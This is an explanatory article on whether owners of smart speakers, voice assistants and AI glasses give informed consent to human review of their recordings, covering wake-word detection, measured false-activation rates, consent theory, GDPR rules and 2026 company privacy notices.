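# Informed consent and always-listening consumer AI devices

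## How always-listening devices capture and share sound

Always-listening devices are consumer products whose microphones stay on so that they can respond to a spoken cue or process nearby speech continuously. The most familiar is the smart speaker, a loudspeaker with a microphone and an internet connection through which people ask a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, for a song or the weather. Phones, watches, headphones and some glasses offer the same assistants, and some pendants process whole conversations. *On the Security and Privacy Challenges of Virtual Assistants* (Bolton, Dargahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of smart speakers in the United States rose from 37 million in December 2017 to 66 million a year later.

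The owner of an always-listening device agrees to the maker's terms while setting it up. Some of what the device then captures goes to human review, in which employees or contractors listen to, read or view users' recordings, usually to check or train the AI. Informed consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily after being told the facts that matter and understanding them. Whether the owner's agreement meets that standard depends partly on those facts, starting with how sound gets from a room to a reviewer.

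### One request, step by step

When someone says, "Alexa, will it rain today?", the speaker's microphone is already on. It feeds a short buffer, a small piece of memory in which the newest sound constantly overwrites the oldest. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic. They found that an upload includes about half a second of sound from before the wake word. The device can send this earlier sound because it had already stored it.

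A small program on the device, the wake-word detector, checks this stream for one word or phrase. On the Echo the detector for "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes and the checking used about half of the processor's time. Apple described the inside of such a detector in a 2017 article on "Hey Siri". The microphone signal arrives as 16,000 measurements a second, which the software cuts into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network (a statistical model that engineers fit to many labelled examples) looks at about twenty slices at a time and estimates how likely it is that the sound belongs to each of some twenty classes, most of them pieces of the phrase. Those pieces have to come in the right order, so the software keeps a running score:

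F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the score for reaching piece i of the phrase at moment t. The software takes the better of two routes to that point, staying on the same piece (with penalty s) or moving on from the one before (with penalty m), and adds q, which measures how well the newest sound matches piece i. This lets "Hey Siri" score well whether it is spoken slowly or quickly. The device wakes if the score for the last piece passes a threshold.

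On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the wake-word detector scored sound from 0 to 1 and treated anything above 0.57 as the wake word. If the score was between 0.1 and 0.57, a "near miss", the light stayed off and the speaker sent nothing to Amazon. Above 0.57, the light came on and the speaker began streaming sound to Amazon's servers, marking where the wake word seemed to be. A more powerful detector on the servers then checked the same sound. If it found no wake word, the servers signaled the speaker to stop, but the speaker had already sent one to two seconds of sound.

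If the second check succeeds, the servers turn the speech into text, work out the request, and send back a spoken answer. The recording and its text then go into cloud storage, as Bolton and colleagues describe. In 2020 Amazon and Google let customers choose to keep recordings for 3 or 18 months. Apple kept recordings for up to 24 months under a random identifier, and said it separated them from data such as location after six months. Clips that fail the second check can also appear in a user's history, where Amazon marked them as audio "not intended for Alexa".

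The company has people listen to a sample of these stored recordings. In July 2019 Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* put the share at "around 0.2 percent of all audio snippets". The reviewers, whom Google calls language experts, transcribe what was said. Clips are also labelled by whether anyone meant to address the device. Engineers then use the labelled clips to train or test the next version of the software. Accidental recordings are especially useful because they show where the detector fails. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020), where several of the researchers who took the Echo apart worked, noted that people transcribe such clips to prevent similar errors. Thorsten Holz, one of those researchers, called this alarming for privacy but quite understandable as engineering.

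### Why a more responsive detector makes more mistakes

A false activation is a recording that starts when nobody meant to address the device. Apple says "are you serious" and "in Syria today" can wake Siri. The device can also make the opposite error and miss a real request. Engineers measure false activations per hour and missed requests as a share of all attempts.

The same threshold affects how often an Echo misses its wake word and how often it responds to something else. Suppose its detector gives a score of 0.50 both to a person mumbling "Alexa" in the next room and to a guest saying "a lesson", one of the phrases that set off Alexa in Schönherr's tests. With the threshold at 0.57, the Echo ignores both. At 0.43, the level it used while playing music or during a call, it responds to both. No threshold would make it respond to the mumble but not the guest, because the scores are the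 same. A company that wants its assistant to work across a noisy kitchen therefore has to accept more recordings of people who were talking to each other.

Letting more genuine requests through can mean stopping far fewer accidental activations. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested software at Samsung that checks again after the assistant has woken and can cancel the response. When the software cancelled at 85% confidence that an activation was accidental, it stopped 55% of accidental activations and let through 94% of clearly recorded genuine requests. When it had to be 95% confident, it let through all of those requests but stopped fewer than 3% of accidental activations.

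Better software can improve both figures at once, usually by analysing more sound. Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues (2020), at Apple, let the detector wait for the words after the trigger phrase in doubtful cases. This delayed only 3% of genuine triggers and cut missed requests by 66%. Apple's later system, described for iOS 17, analyses the whole utterance before confirming that the speaker was talking to Siri. On recent hardware, all of this happens on the device. Samsung's version also uses a record of the user's past reactions, such as saying "stop". At 90% confidence, it stopped 41% of accidental activations, compared with 25% without that record. However, it runs after the speech has been transcribed and cancels the response silently, so users would get fewer baffling replies but would also lose the clue that the device had activated by mistake.

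Even a very good detector will sometimes make mistakes, because at a hundred slices a second it scores more than eight million moments a day. Apple wrote in 2017 that it needed thousands of hours of recordings to test for false-alarm rates as low as one a week. In *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation*, Garg, Chang and colleagues (2021) used 2,000 hours of speech without the trigger phrase, plus recordings from 80 households that used a smart speaker daily for two weeks. At one false alarm a week, 2,000 hours would contain about twelve.

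### How often it happens

Two laboratory studies from 2020 measured how often smart speakers activate by accident. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix shows, with more than a million words of dialogue, to seven speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon (whose Invoke ran Microsoft's assistant, Cortana). They filmed the speakers to see when their lights came on, logged network traffic and, where Amazon and Google offered it, checked the list of recordings in the user's account. They played everything once in Boston and once in London, and used the subtitles to discard activations where a character had actually said the wake word.

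The study's best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, comes from exposing one speaker, a Google Home Mini, to one show, *The West Wing*. Across all twelve shows, the highest rate for any speaker was 0.40 an hour, according to Dubois and colleagues' summary. Even that slightly overstates the rate for a single evening's viewing, because the researchers counted a passage if it set off the speaker in either of two playings, and most passages did so only some of the time. They found no evidence that the speakers record constantly. Most activations were short, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch a sentence or two of a private conversation. Unclear speech and foreign speech both caused more activations, and *Narcos*, which has much of its dialogue in Spanish, produced the most per word.

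Schönherr and colleagues placed eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, taped light sensors over their indicator lights, and played them 13 days of television, news and speech recordings. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times and had two people confirm that nobody had said the wake word or a similar word, such as "Alexander". Dividing their trigger counts by the 312 hours of recordings gives rates that can be compared with those of the other study.

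| Speaker and wake word | Dubois and colleagues, per hour | Schönherr and colleagues, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Harman Kardon Invoke, "Cortana" | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Amazon Echo Dot, "Echo" | 0.40 (2nd generation) | 0.14 (3rd generation) |
| Apple HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The HomePod figures differ by more than a factor of ten. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, since Dubois and colleagues counted "Siri" without "Hey" as a false activation, while the other team excluded related words and any trigger that failed to repeat. Software versions also differed. Neither explanation fits Cortana, which did worse under the stricter rules. A speaker near a television probably made between one false activation in a day or more of playing time and one every couple of hours, depending on the make and the wake word. About half of the accidental triggers in the second study also passed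 the cloud check, after which ten seconds or more of speech could go to the company, but only 8 of Cortana's 197 did.

The speakers' lights were mostly reliable. For the Amazon and Google speakers, Dubois and colleagues found that the lights and the account history matched in at least 96% of cases. Schönherr's team found that sound left the device only while the light was on, except with Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off. An owner watching the light could usually have known that the speaker was sending sound, but few people watch their speaker while they talk to somebody else.

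These measurements are six years old, and makers have changed their detectors since. Newer studies measure different things. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a month in older people's homes with a separate recorder running, which caught activation errors that a company's own logs usually miss. Almost a quarter of 2,552 queries went wrong, but that figure includes every kind of failure, not just false activations. Saraswat and colleagues, at Samsung, call false wake-ups "a persistent challenge" in 2026. Their test set held 1,309 accidental activations out of 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, but that share reflects how they built the set, not how often accidental activations happen. People had labelled every one of those interactions as intended or not, so human review of users' interactions continues in some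 form.

### What a review rate of 0.2% means for one household

If reviewers hear 0.2% of clips, any single clip is very unlikely to be heard, but the chance that they hear at least one clip from a given device grows as clips accumulate. As an illustration, assume that a smart speaker makes one false activation a day, that every accidental clip is stored, and that reviewers hear a random 0.2% of stored clips. Each clip then has a 0.998 chance of going unheard, so the chance that a reviewer hears at least one of the year's 365 accidental clips is 1 − 0.998^365, or about 52%.

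Each assumption can change the estimate. The assumed rate of one false activation a day is what the worst speakers in the Dubois study would produce with two and a half hours of television. Google's own speaker did much better in Schönherr's tests, with 16 false activations according to the paper's text and 23 according to its table, which lowers the chance to between 14% and 19% at four hours of television a day. In September 2019 Google repeated the 0.2% figure in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* and said that reviewers heard only clips from people who had switched on a setting called Voice & Audio Activity (VAA), so the chance would be zero for anyone with it off. Google also promised to exclude existing users from review until they had confirmed that they wanted the setting on.

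There are also reasons to think the number is higher. Reviewers may not sample at random, because accidental clips are useful. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS went through about 1,000 leaked Google clips and found that more than a tenth were accidental; Android Authority (2019) gives the count as 135. Google said in its July post, which TelecomTV reprinted, that reviewers had instructions not to transcribe background conversations, but a reviewer still has to hear a background conversation to recognise it as one.

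### Devices that do not wait for a wake word

The devices discussed so far use a wake word to determine which sound leaves the room. Pendants and watches built for continuous capture instead process nearby speech all the time to produce the transcripts or summaries their buyers want. The idea of a false activation does not apply to them, because recording conversations that nobody addressed to the device is their normal operation. A speaker that made one ten-second false activation every day would pick up about an hour of unintended speech in a year, while a continuous-capture pendant can pick up an hour of conversation not addressed to it during one lunch. Not every watch works this way. The Apple Watch of 2017 ran its wake-word detector only after the wearer raised a wrist.

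Continuous capture also makes it harder to say what counts as recording. A device can turn speech into text and delete the sound. Its maker can then truthfully say that it keeps no audio, even though the owner's app holds a full transcript of the conversation. *Some Ray-Ban Meta owners say their glasses are listening without being asked* (Keverenge, 2026) cites an argument in *The Verge* that AI hardware is blurring the meaning of "recording" in this way.

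Smart glasses add a camera. Ray-Ban Meta glasses respond to the phrase "Hey Meta" and have a light that shows other people when the camera is capturing, with another light inside the frame for the wearer. Reviewers of speaker clips hear a few seconds of voices, but footage from glasses can show faces, screens and rooms. In March 2026, contractors in Nairobi described watching intimate scenes that the glasses had filmed. Keverenge also mentions reports that Meta is exploring "super sensing" glasses, which could sense continuously and drop the recording light.

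### The Meta fault of October 2026

Wake-word gates can also fail in ways that the 2020 experiments did not test for. In October 2026, an owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses reported on Reddit that saved audio and transcripts of ordinary conversations had appeared in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said "Hey Meta". The owner said this had happened with three pairs, from the second and third generations, with the setting "Respond without Hey Meta" turned off. The owner also said that the inner light had sometimes come on during normal conversation and that the problem had started after a firmware update. Several other owners described similar activations.

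On 13 October Meta told Android Authority, for which Keverenge was writing, that "This issue has been resolved" and that people can review and delete their voice logs in settings. Keverenge had not reproduced the behaviour and saw no evidence that it was widespread. Meta's reply suggests that something was wrong. The behaviour began suddenly after an update, on three pairs, which looks more like a software fault than three detectors mistaking similar-sounding words for the wake phrase, though only Meta can confirm this. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reported that Meta's support staff had first advised the owner to switch off microphone and camera permissions, turn off wear detection, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates. The owner objected that this would disable the product's main functions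 and explain nothing.

As of December 2026, a user is suing Meta in federal court in California, in a proposed class action over recordings made without the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). On 20 October, Arntz (2026) noted in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* that Meta had not explained the cause, how many people were affected or what happened to the audio. Owners can delete the clips they find in the app, but they cannot tell from Meta's statement whether anyone had already listened to them.

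## What informed consent requires

An owner who taps "Agree" while setting up a smart speaker gives the company some kind of permission. Whether that permission amounts to informed consent depends on a standard that doctors, judges and philosophers developed for surgery and medical experiments, long before companies sold always-listening devices.

The standard goes back to the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, where the defence argued that the doctors' experiments had been no worse than medical research elsewhere. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 helped the prosecution by setting out some of the differences (Manson and O'Neill, *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, 2007). Under the Code, research subjects must have legal capacity, choose without force, fraud, deceit or duress, and know enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". By 2004 the Declaration of Helsinki, a later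 code for medical research, also required researchers to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest and to make sure that subjects had understood. Doctors had meanwhile begun to seek consent for ordinary treatment, and lawmakers extended the requirement to data protection law, which covers recordings of people's voices.

### The five elements

Most accounts break informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) accordingly hold that a person gives informed consent to an intervention if and only if they receive a thorough disclosure about it, comprehend the disclosure, act voluntarily, are competent to act, and consent to the intervention.

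Nobody can disclose every fact, so courts have needed a rule for which facts to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what doctors conventionally mention. The reasonable person standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard requires what the particular patient would, given her own values. The choice of standard matters a great deal for smart speakers. If no company mentioned that people may listen to recordings, the professional standard wouldn't require any of them to. Under the reasonable person standard, they would probably have to, because a reasonable buyer would probably want to know that a stranger may hear a clip from her living room. The individual standard would require more for a therapist who sees clients at home,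 because she would want to know a good deal more.

Understanding is a separate element of informed consent because people can read something without understanding it. Volunteers in clinical trials often don't understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce general knowledge rather than to treat them. Similarly, the owner of a smart speaker could think the company keeps a recording only to answer their request, when it also uses the recording to develop the product.

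Consent must be voluntary, so it cannot be coerced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say, roughly, that a person is coerced if someone gets her agreement by threatening to leave her seriously worse off than she is, or ought to be. Consent also requires competence, the ability to perform a particular task, so a person can be competent for one task and not another. A seven-year-old can competently ask a speaker for a song, but few seven-year-olds could competently decide whether a company should keep the recording.

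Faden and Beauchamp think the list is a poor definition because it reflects the concerns of malpractice law, which focuses on what the doctor told the patient. A physician undergoing a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure. By the same reasoning, an engineer who runs a company's review programme could give informed consent to it without reading any notice.

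They also replace bare consent with authorization. A patient who simply goes along with the doctor's orders has assented but has not used any authority of his own. To authorize an act, a person must understand that she is giving someone else permission to do it and taking on some responsibility for the result. Probably few people tapping through a setup screen think of themselves as partly responsible if a contractor later hears them arguing.

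### Authorizing an act and satisfying a rule

In Faden and Beauchamp's stricter sense, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They call this autonomous authorization. Hospitals and courts often use the term "informed consent" for any permission that satisfies the institution's rules, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent.

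Autonomous authorization and legally valid consent can exist without each other. In one example, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin after years of thought and long discussions with the transplant team and her friends. Her autonomous authorization has no legal effect because the state sets the age of consent for surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not.

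Setup screens are much better at producing effective consent than at producing autonomous authorization, because a company can record a customer's tap but not what she thought she was permitting. Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need something they can check, but argue that autonomous authorization should be the benchmark for any set of consent rules, and that anyone who defends a departure from it bears the burden of proof.

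One way to compare two sets of consent rules is by their results. Other things being equal, the better set produces more real authorizations, rejects fewer of them on a technicality, and wrongly counts fewer people as consenting. Suppose a single checkbox covering all the terms gets a yes from 100 buyers, of whom 20 understand that people may listen and mean to allow it. A separate question about human listeners gets a yes from 30 buyers, of whom 28 understand and mean it. If neither method rejects any real authorizations, the separate question is better, because it produces 28 of them instead of 20 and wrongly counts 2 people as consenting instead of 80. The company would prefer the checkbox, which gives it recordings from more than three times as many people.

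Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and note that people who write contracts usually speak of "express written consent". O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, also sees informed consent in everyday dealings such as shopping or taking clothes to the cleaners, which are acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows how the others' actions will affect them.

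However, a smart speaker may not need consent as formal as surgery does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring consent grows stronger as an intervention becomes riskier or more private, and as the person carrying it out has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A speaker in a bedroom poses little physical danger, but it is in a very private place and its maker has a commercial use for the recordings. That seems to call for more explicit consent than a blood test, where holding out an arm is enough.

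### Consent to one description of an act

Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving a particular norm. In 2016, Manson gave such norms the form "S may not do X, unless R consents." For example, a company may not have a stranger listen to a couple talking in bed unless the couple agrees. By agreeing, they communicate that they are lifting this prohibition for this company and this act, and every other prohibition remains in force. If they allow a reviewer to transcribe clips, the reviewer still may not play the clips to friends.

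Which prohibition a person meant to lift by consenting depends on how the other party described the act. O'Neill points out that consent, like belief, is an attitude towards a proposition. Someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O, if she has never heard the formula. Similarly, a person can consent to A without consenting to B, even if A entails B, because she may not see the connection. Consent to an act also does not automatically extend to its consequences.

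O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue and then objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill writes, "As a point of logic the parents were right," even though organs consist of tissue and the form could be read as covering them.

Suppose a speaker in a bedroom activates by mistake and uploads ten seconds of talk, which a contractor transcribes so that engineers can improve the wake-word detector. "We use recordings to improve our services" accurately describes what happened, and "a contractor may hear you in your bedroom" would have been an accurate warning. A customer can agree to the first statement without agreeing to the second. She may think that only software processes the recordings, and that "recordings" means the requests she made on purpose. The first statement also doesn't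 entail the second, since a company could improve its services without anyone listening. Her agreement therefore covers the contractor less clearly than the Alder Hey parents' agreement covered the organs.

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, adds that consent may fail to legitimate an act if the description was "economical with the truth". Describing an act's purpose but omitting who carries it out seems a fair example. The omitted fact also matters most to the norm, because people in a bedroom care above all about who can hear them.

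A company could object that this argument would require it to disclose endless details, including the city where the server stands and the make of the reviewer's headphones. O'Neill agrees that wholly specific consent is impossible and that adding detail can make consent worse. Some critics therefore doubt that anyone can consent to such devices at all. She instead proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. A notice could then leave the server's location to a second page, but it should mention human listeners on the first, because most people who would object to them have no reason to go looking for them.

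Withdrawing consent works less well for recordings than for many other things. O'Neill notes that a surgeon cannot put an appendix back. Similarly, an owner who changes her mind can stop future review and delete stored clips, but this doesn't change what a contractor has already heard.

In the discussion of her paper, O'Neill accepted that general consent could cover research on anonymised data with proper safeguards, provided that people knew from the outset about such secondary uses. A company would have difficulty relying on this for audio, which is hard to anonymise. Apple stored recordings under a random identifier, which removes the account name, but a person can say her own name in the clip.

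### What is not consent

**Accepting terms.** Tapping "Agree" is evidence of consent, like a signature. It shows that the person wanted to get past the screen. If she knew what the terms described, it may also show that she wanted to permit it. She can accept a contract as a whole without having any particular clause in mind.

**Continuing to use the product.** Silence or conduct can express consent where a convention gives it that meaning. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has consented to a blood test, and someone who says "Alexa, set a timer" has consented to the speaker's recording that request. No similar convention makes using a kitchen speaker count as permission for a contractor to hear a quarrel that activated the device by mistake. O'Neill warns against inferring consent from inaction, because the person may only have failed to notice what is going on.

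Some owners know that people may listen and acquiesce, out of idleness or because objecting would be too much trouble. They may even be quite happy with it. But consent is a power that a person has to exercise, and the legal article *Contentment is not consent* explains that they must also communicate that they are exercising it. An owner who reads a news story about human review and shrugs has communicated nothing to the company.

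An owner who trusts Apple expects it to behave well, but may have no view on exactly what it does. Many patients treat consent this way. In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, one of the most popular explanations of "informed consent" was that patients let the doctor do whatever he thinks is necessary or best. Trust can become consent when someone knowingly hands over a decision. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make every decision about her treatment, but she would have to realize how much authority she was giving away. A customer who assumes that the company would never let anyone listen is trusting it not to do something its terms may permit.

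### Consent in European data protection law

Under Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) (European Parliament and Council, 2016), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must signal agreement through a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented. If a written declaration also deals with other matters, the request for consent must stand out from them. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, according to ISW Legal's summary of the article, *Conditions for consent*.

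Recital 32 of the regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 32 UK GDPR*) accepts a ticked box as consent, but not silence, inactivity or a box the company ticked in advance. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, the European Data Protection Board (2020) presumes that consent is not "freely given" if a company makes it a non-negotiable part of its terms. Its example is a photo-editing app that will not work unless users let it track their location for advertising. Editing a photo does not require the user's location, so the consent is invalid.

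| | Autonomous authorization | GDPR consent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person must substantially understand what she permits | The company must supply certain information in a suitable form |
| Sign of agreement | Anything that expresses an intention to authorize | A statement or clear affirmative action that the company can prove |
| Making the service conditional on agreement | Does not by itself make the choice involuntary | Usually invalidates consent to processing that the service does not need |
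| Acting without consent | Usually wrong if the intrusion is substantial | Lawful if one of five other legal grounds applies |

Faden and Beauchamp would class GDPR consent as effective consent, since it is defined by rules that a company can meet or break. These rules follow the ethical standard unusually closely and are stricter about pressure, but they can still reject consent that meets the standard or accept consent that does not. A customer who reads a clear explanation of human review, welcomes it and leaves a pre-ticked box alone has arguably authorized the review, but her consent is invalid under the GDPR. Another who ticks a separate, clearly worded box without reading it may have given valid consent without authorizing anything.

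Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and others include a contract and the company's "legitimate interests". A company can therefore lawfully process recordings that the device's owner never agreed to share, if another ground applies. The European Data Protection Board also points out that a company with consent must still follow the GDPR's other principles, such as fairness and necessity.

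### Three buyers

Suppose someone buys a smart speaker and taps "Agree" without reading anything. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she has not authorized human review of her recordings, because she does not know it happens. Other philosophers put more weight on whether she had a chance to understand. In a University of Oxford seminar, *Waiver or Understanding*, Sreenivasan argued that valid consent does not require a person to understand the standard disclosure. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, also reject the view that consent is valid only as an autonomous authorization, and hold that treating the person fairly is enough. If a patient could have understood a simple explanation but did not bother to listen, it seems harsh to blame the doctor.

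A buyer who skips the terms could still be said to have consented if the speaker's setup screen stated in two plain sentences that people may listen to recordings. That argument fails if the policy mentioned only improving the company's services, because reading it would not have told her that people may listen. A long policy that mentions reviewers on its ninth page falls in between, and its length weakens the company's case. The buyer's attitude also matters. If she thinks the terms may contain something unpleasant and accepts the risk, she has knowingly taken a gamble, which some philosophers would count as consent. She has not taken that gamble if she assumes the terms contain nothing unusual.

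The second buyer reads every word and concludes that only software will analyse the recordings. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand everything the other party ought to disclose. This seems right for minor details. If she thought the company kept clips for 12 months when it kept them for 18, few people would say she had not agreed to storage. But according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person must understand what she is authorizing, and she thought she was authorizing analysis by a machine. So her consent does not cover review by a human, whether or not the company meant to mislead her.

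Whether the company is to blame is a separate question that depends on what it knew. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. A company cannot observe each customer's confusion, but it can survey its customers, and if it learns that many of them share this buyer's mistake, it has the same reason to explain again. The GDPR could lead to a different result because it focuses on the information supplied, so a clear notice may meet the legal requirement even if this buyer misread it.

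A refusal does not require the same understanding as consent. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because she has the facts wrong, doctors still may not operate on her. Likewise, if a buyer switches off human review because she wrongly believes that reviewers can see her through the speaker, her refusal still counts.

The third buyer understands that people may listen, dislikes it, and finds that every comparable speaker comes with the same condition. Bioethicists argue about a similar case, in which a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Some say his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with terrible side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks doctors wrong her by giving it to her when she agrees. Miller and Wertheimer respond that consent is involuntary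 only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away.

By that test the third buyer consents, though reluctantly, because she can choose not to buy the speaker and be no worse off than before. But if she already owns it, and the company adds human review in an update and disables the speaker of anyone who refuses, the company is threatening to take away something she has paid for. That resembles coercion, although losing a cheap speaker may not make her "seriously" worse off. Losing it would be much more serious for someone who cannot use her hands and depends on voice control to make calls and turn on the lights.

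The GDPR is more protective here. Under the Board's reasoning about the photo app, a company cannot rely on consent to human review if it requires that consent to use a speaker that can answer requests without review. In the trial example, the poor man's decision to take part would look much more voluntary if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined. A speaker company can do the equivalent by letting the device work just as well for people who refuse review. Google's 2019 promise to ask existing users before reviewing their clips was a step in this direction, provided that users who refused kept their other features.

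## What users are told and what they understand

Someone who owns a smart speaker may not know that people review its recordings. The company may never have told her, or it may have told her somewhere she did not look or in words she misunderstood. She may also have understood the notice when she set up the speaker and forgotten it a year later. In each case she lacks knowledge that informed consent requires, but the remedies differ. Rewriting a privacy policy in plain language, for example, does not help someone who never opens it.

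### What the companies say in 2026

Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta now state in writing that people may review some of what their assistants capture. They differ in how plainly they say so and in how likely a buyer is to see it.

Under Siri's standard settings, Apple stores transcripts but not audio, and it "may review a subset of these transcripts", according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 11 February 2026. If an owner opts in to Improve Siri and Dictation, Apple can also keep the audio for up to two years, or longer if someone has reviewed it. Apple says in *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, that only its employees hear audio, and it calls the reviewers "graders". Reviewers may also see related details, such as the names of the owner's contacts. Apple asks people whether to opt in when they set up an iPhone or iPad, and they can change their answer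 later in the settings under Analytics & Improvements.

Amazon describes human review on undated help pages. The first question in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* is whether Alexa records all conversations, and the answer is no. The page mentions human review only under its ninth and last question, about how recordings improve Amazon's services: "humans review an extremely small sample of your Alexa interactions". The same words appear under question 14 of the much longer *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Neither question 9 nor question 14 mentions people, so an owner scanning the questions to find out whether anyone listens would probably miss the answer.

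Google is blunter with people who use its Gemini assistant on phones, in cars and on televisions. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, it asks them not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Owners of Google's home devices get a different page, *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, where Google explains that it saves requests for 18 months by default and uses them to improve its services and train AI models. That page does not mention reviewers, and it sends owners to the Nest Privacy Hub for more information.

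Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), in effect from 22 July 2025, states, "We use machine learning and trained reviewers to process this data". By default, Meta stores voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year, and it changes the pitch of the recordings that people review.

| Assistant | What people may review | What the owner can do about it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, standard settings | Some transcripts | Turn Siri off; the notice offers no separate switch for transcripts | Apple, February 2026 |
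| Siri, after opting in | Some audio and transcripts | Opt out again, which returns her to the standard settings | Apple, October 2026 |
| Alexa | A small sample of interactions | Change how Amazon uses voice recordings, in the Alexa app's privacy menu | Amazon, undated |
| Gemini on phones and in cars | Some chats | Turn off "Keep activity", though some review for safety continues | Google, October 2026 |
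| Meta AI on glasses | Stored recordings and transcripts | Delete them in the Meta AI app | Meta, July 2025 |

The companies do not claim that consent covers all of this. Google tells users in the European Union and the United Kingdom that it relies on consent to use their audio to improve its services, but on its legitimate interests to use their chats for the same purpose. Apple's standard notice ends with "By using Siri, Dictation, or Siri Suggestions, you agree and consent", followed by a long list of what Apple may do. Under this wording, using Siri counts as agreeing to human review, even for someone who does not know that reviewers exist.

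### Never told

In February 2019, an Echo owner could have read Amazon's privacy policy without learning that Amazon paid people to listen to recordings. According to *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), policies did not clearly state that people might review recordings, and the practice was still secret when the survey was run that month. After the press reported it, Amazon added an explanation to an FAQ on its website (TechCrunch, 2019). Amazon also said that customers who had opted out of helping to develop new Alexa features were already exempt from human review. An owner could therefore have opted out of human review without knowing it existed.

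Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that fetched recordings from their Amazon or Google account, chose five at random and asked the same questions about each. The researchers never heard the clips. Asking about real recordings is better than asking about privacy in general, because participants had to decide whether they minded someone hearing a specific request, such as one for a particular song. The survey's timing also makes it a useful record of what owners thought of human review before news of it could influence them.

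In 15.3% of cases, owners said it would be unacceptable for a computer program to check the clip for quality, compared with 31.3% for a human working for the company. The survey put the two questions side by side, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently. But most of the clips were requests for things like music, volume changes and timers. Opposition to human review would probably have been higher for the overheard conversations that reviewers also receive.

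The survey also suggests that someone who agrees to "improving our services" has not necessarily agreed to human listeners. Owners accepted the use of 74.0% of the recordings to improve the assistant's performance but rejected human review for 31.3%. Because these figures add up to more than 100%, the owner must have accepted the purpose but rejected human review for at least 5% of the recordings. The real share was probably larger, since that minimum assumes that owners rejected human review for every recording whose use they did not accept, which is unlikely. A company that had asked these owners only about the purpose would have got permission from some who objected to human review.

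In 2026 companies disclose that human review happens but leave out many details. Amazon does not say in its two help pages how small its "extremely small sample" is, how it picks the sample, or who employs the reviewers. A buyer might not mind the company's own staff hearing a clip but object to an outside contractor. She could learn from Apple's notice who employs its audio reviewers, and Google mentions reviewers from its service providers.

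### Told but not seen

Malkin and colleagues also measured how many owners had found the information that companies did publish. Amazon and Google each had a web page where owners could play and delete their stored recordings. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew the page existed, 28 knew they could delete recordings there, and nine had done so. Owners who knew about deletion but had never used it said they had nothing they needed to delete.

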